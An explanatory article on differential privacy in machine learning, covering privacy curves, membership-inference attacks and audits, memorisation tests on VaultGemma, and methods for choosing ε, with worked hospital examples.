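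| ε | μ | Even-odds limit from ε alone | Even-odds limit from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 73% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 88% | 60% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 98% | 68% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 80% |

So ε = 8 is a weak guarantee here, but it still provides some protection. The curve also allows fairer comparisons. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private in every respect than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵, even though its ε is larger.

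Gomez and colleagues therefore want developers to report μ. As a rule of thumb, μ describes DP-SGD well if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training takes at least 400 steps. VaultGemma trained for enough steps, but its noise multiplier was only 0.61, so the last column of the table may not apply to it. Google published one (ε, δ) pair for the model, which by itself keeps a guess that starts at 50% from rising above 88%.

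### Why real attacks usually fall short

Even the full curve is calculated for an unusually well-placed attacker, who knows every other record, sees the model after each training step and may have designed the rest of the training set to expose the target. Gomez and colleagues point out that attacks under these conditions come close to the calculated limits, so the limits can't be far too high for such an attacker. But an ordinary attacker sees only the finished model, knows little about the other records and targets a record that nobody made easy to detect.

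Some ordinary records are still unsafe. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, attacked networks trained without privacy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Their attacker trains other networks, some with the target image and some without it, records each one's confidence on that image, and checks which group the attacked network resembles more. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this attack identified 4% of the training images. They also used 20,000 networks to measure the risk to each image separately, and the attack succeeded 99.9% of the time on the most exposed one.

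The most exposed images had wrong labels or showed something unusual, such as a boat on land. These are the long-tail examples that Feldman expects an accurate network to memorise. Averaging an attack's success over the whole dataset hides how exposed they are. Aerni and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary algorithm that only outputs whether one particular person's record is in the data. That person has no privacy, but an attack on the algorithm does barely better than chance when averaged over 50,000 records.

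A weak attack can also be misleading. Aerni and colleagues tested five defences that lack a formal guarantee. One defence scrambles the confidence scores that accompany a network's predictions. The standard attack identified only 2.1% of the network's training images, but an attack that used only the predicted labels identified almost three times as many. Another defence trains its final network on synthetic images alone. On average it appeared to be among the most private of the five, but an attack identified 72.2% of the deliberately mislabelled images in its original training data.

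A third defence came with a proof that its main step reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries it about that record only, but the proof didn't consider similar records. When a mislabelled image had a duplicate in the data, the wrong label could leak through the duplicate, and the attack's success rate on such images rose from 13.8% to 52.7%. A failed attack is therefore evidence only about that attack and the records it targeted, and a cleverer attacker may do much better.

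### Audits

A successful attack, by contrast, proves something about ε. Rearranging the first inequality gives

ε ≥ ln[(true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate].

An auditor can use this to put a lower bound on the leakage. Suppose the auditor trains 1,000 models with a planted record (a canary) and 1,000 without it. The attack classifies 300 models in the first group and 10 in the second as trained with the canary. The ratio is 30, which suggests that ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. Some of the difference may be due to chance, so the auditor uses the lowest plausible true positive rate, 27.2%, and the highest plausible false positive rate, 1.83%. These rates give a lower bound on ε of 2.7, with 95% confidence.

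If the hospital had claimed ε = 1 with a tiny δ, the audit would reveal a mistake in its software or its calculations. If it had claimed ε = 8, the audit's result would be consistent with the claim, but wouldn't show whether a better attack could get closer to 8.

Large values of ε are also hard to demonstrate. Even if the attack were right about all 2,000 models, the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.37%, and the auditor could establish only that ε is at least 5.6. An audit may therefore produce a small lower bound because the auditor tested too few models.

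Training thousands of large models is usually impossible, so Aerni and colleagues plant 500 canaries at once, include each in the training data of a random half of 64 models, and pool the results. The attack's success rate depends heavily on the choice of canaries. It would be about 4% with 500 random photographs, but it is 63% with the 500 most exposed. With randomly mislabelled photographs, it comes close to the 99.9% reached on the single most exposed photograph.

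They also tested DP-SGD with so little noise that its formal guarantee was meaningless. One version had an ε above 100 million and classified 91% of new images correctly. Attacks succeeded at least 5.5 times as often against the other defences of similar accuracy. This is the best evidence in their study that a huge ε can overstate the practical risk, since clipping and a little noise evidently weaken the known attacks. But when they raised DP-SGD's accuracy to about 92%, it no longer gave reasonable protection either.

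### VaultGemma and repeated text

The same difference between typical and exposed records explains two apparently conflicting results about VaultGemma. For the technical report, *VaultGemma*, Google sampled about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google found no exact or near-copies, while every non-private Gemma model produced some. With 95% confidence, the copying rate for passages sampled this way is below about three in a million.

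Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, chose 14,460 passages that a model was much more likely to memorise. Each passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and always continues in the same way. They left out passages with trivial endings, such as one word repeated.

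| Model | Completed exactly | Completed with at most 10% of tokens wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 7.6% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% |

VaultGemma completed about 1,100 passages exactly. When the attackers allowed some randomness and took the best of five attempts, its completion rate rose to 9.8%, compared with 13.6% for Gemma 2 2B.

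These results are compatible with VaultGemma's guarantee, which protects single sequences of 1,024 tokens. If a passage appears in five sequences, group privacy raises ε from 2 to 10. The guarantee then allows a completion that would otherwise have had a one in 22,000 chance to become almost certain.

Five copies probably don't explain every success, though. One completion was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking code calculated from a file. The chance of guessing it is about one in 10²⁴, which is still negligible when multiplied by 22,000. The additive term matters more, but for five copies it is at most about one in 80,000. If the guarantee holds, the hash very probably appeared in more than five sequences. By the eleventh copy, the bound on the additive term exceeds 1 and no longer limits anything. That many copies is plausible, because five is only the minimum in the Pile,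 the rest of the web may contain others, and Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times.

Diwan and colleagues couldn't inspect the training data, so they don't know how often each passage appeared in VaultGemma's training data, or whether all of them did. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of privacy. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same data mixture but is twice as large, and larger models tend to memorise more. Llama 3.2 1B is about the same size as VaultGemma but was trained on different data. VaultGemma is also a generally weaker model, which may account for some of the difference.

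Diwan and colleagues also sent the model 200 short prompts asking for the contact details of people with common first names. In two cases, a web search confirmed that the answer matched a real person. One answer gave the surname, employer and website of a man who works for Westminster City Council, along with an email address that exists. The study used six templates and ten names, which make only 60 different prompts. The model always gave its most likely continuation, so there were at most 60 different answers, and the two matches shouldn't be read as a leak rate of 1%. The model could also have combined a common name with a well-known employer by chance. Diwan and colleagues say the two cases aren't calibrated evidence of memorization.

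Whether the copied passages matter for privacy depends on what they contain. A software licence that appears on thousands of websites isn't secret, but a private phone number can also appear on many pages. Google chose the sequence as its unit because its documents don't come sorted by person. It says in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that protecting all of a user's data together would be better where data is clearly linked to users. A hospital, for example, knows which records belong to which patient.

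### What to report besides epsilon

A hospital could lower its published ε without protecting anyone better by stating the guarantee per visit instead of per patient. If patients have up to five visits each, this switch cuts ε by 80%, although the algorithm is the same.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, therefore recommends that developers report not just ε and δ but also the unit of privacy, whether people have to trust a central organisation with their raw data, and which uses of the data the guarantee covers. The guarantee might cover only the final training run, for example, and not the earlier runs that engineers used to choose the settings.

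The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives similar advice in the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). In the draft, Near and Darais (2023) describe ε and the unit of privacy as the most direct measure of a guarantee's strength. They add that two guarantees with the same ε and δ aren't directly comparable if their units of privacy differ.

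The draft guidelines say that an ε of at most 1 gives strong protection in most cases. They also say that many deployments use values between 1 and 20, but that values near 20 don't always give meaningful protection. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), the final guidelines keep this range and add a finding from one study that an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection. These values aren't rules, and when NIST released the guidelines, co-author Gary Howarth said, "There is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness."

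Experts also disagree. Those interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) mentioned epsilon values from 0.001 to 20. Five considered values of 4 or below common or ideal, while two found values up to 10 reasonable.

Engineers often choose ε by looking at the values others have used. Altman, Ayalde and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, observe that the few published values are becoming de facto benchmarks. They propose that NIST host a public registry, building on an existing one with more than 30 deployments. A registry would make unusual choices easier to notice, but a common value isn't necessarily safe, because an organisation may have chosen a large ε only because it had too little data to get useful results with a smaller one.

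### Starting from the harm

An organisation can instead decide how much an attacker may learn, and work backwards to ε. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, propose a method of this kind, in which the organisation sets limits on an attacker's odds of learning sensitive information and converts them to values of ε. For membership in a training set, the conversion is simple:

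ε = ln(highest acceptable odds / starting odds).

If an attacker starts with a 10% suspicion and the hospital wants to keep it from rising above 25%, the odds can rise from 1:9 to at most 1:3. That is a factor of 3, so ε can be at most ln 3, or about 1.1. If the hospital accepts 50%, ε can be as high as 2.2. A patients' group could discuss these percentages much more easily than ε. But the limit on ε depends on the starting suspicion, which will differ between attackers.

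Economists go further and weigh the harm against the value of accurate results. In 2014, Justin Hsu and colleagues proposed a method based on compensation. Let E be the loss that a person can expect from harmful events if they stay out of a study. Under pure differential privacy, joining can multiply the probability of each event by at most e^ε, so it adds at most

(e^ε − 1) · E

to the expected loss. The organiser pays each participant this amount, and looks for a number of participants and an ε that give accurate enough results within the budget.

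Suppose each patient already has a 1% chance of losing $10,000 through discrimination, so the expected loss E is $100. At ε = 0.1, each patient should receive $10.50 for joining, or about $10,500 for 1,000 patients. At ε = 1, each should receive $172, or $172,000 in total.

For small ε, the total compensation is roughly nεE, and the privacy noise in an average of n results between 0 and 1 is √2/(nε). Both depend only on the product of n and ε, so the hospital could recruit 2,000 patients at ε = 0.05 for about the same compensation as 1,000 patients at ε = 0.1, with the same privacy noise. The larger sample would have less sampling error, which would reduce the total error from 0.021 to 0.018. If recruiting is cheap, it is therefore better to recruit more participants and use a smaller ε.

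The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of E, and few organisations know how likely their data is to hurt someone or how much the harm would cost that person. It is also uninformative when ε is large. At ε = 8, the formula gives almost $300,000 per patient for a loss that can't exceed $10,000, so it doesn't rule out the patient losing the whole amount.

In 2019, John Abowd and Ian Schmutte applied economic reasoning to official statistics, which pose a different problem because everyone shares the benefits of accuracy. They treat accuracy and privacy as goods that society has to trade against each other. The best ε is the one at which a slight increase would harm people as much through lost privacy as it would benefit them through better statistics. To find it, a government has to know how much people value privacy and accuracy, and it still has to decide what to do about those who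 value privacy far more than the average person.

### A small epsilon, or a large one with audits?

The case for a small ε is that it guarantees protection even in the worst case, which an audit can't do. At ε = 0.1, an attacker who starts with even odds guesses right at most 52.5% of the time, even with future methods and however unusual the target's record is. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) criticizes some deployments for using an ε above 50, calling their data "DP-protected", and never testing how much it reveals. The criticism is fair, because a guarantee that allows an attacker to be nearly certain gives no reason for trust. But the paper also argues that a small ε is incompatible with useful data releases, so it doesn't treat lowering ε as an easy remedy.

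Supporters of larger values reply that most of the privacy loss ε allows never occurs. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that research on attacks and audits now gives clearer guidance on how ε relates to actual leakage. It also argues that the unit of privacy and what an attacker can see matter even more than the exact value of ε.

The 2020 US census is a good test of this view. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) gives the final setting as ε = 18.19 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and reports that the Census Bureau showed by experiment that a larger ε could still protect against a privacy attack. The ε alone would allow almost perfect guesses. However, Gomez and colleagues calculated the privacy curve for the settings that the bureau released in August 2022 and found a μ of about 2.7, which means that an attacker who starts with even odds can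 guess correctly at most 91% of the time. At a false positive rate of 1%, the true positive rate can't exceed about 65%. This is much weaker protection than most people would expect from a census, but the limit is proven and doesn't depend on which attacks the bureau tried.

A large ε is therefore easier to defend when the full curve still gives a useful limit. When it doesn't, as with an ε of 100 million, the only evidence for privacy is that attacks have failed. Relying on that evidence may be acceptable for a model that stays on a hospital's own server, since the hospital can withdraw the model if someone finds a better attack. It is much riskier for a model that anyone can download, like VaultGemma, because nobody can recall the copies.
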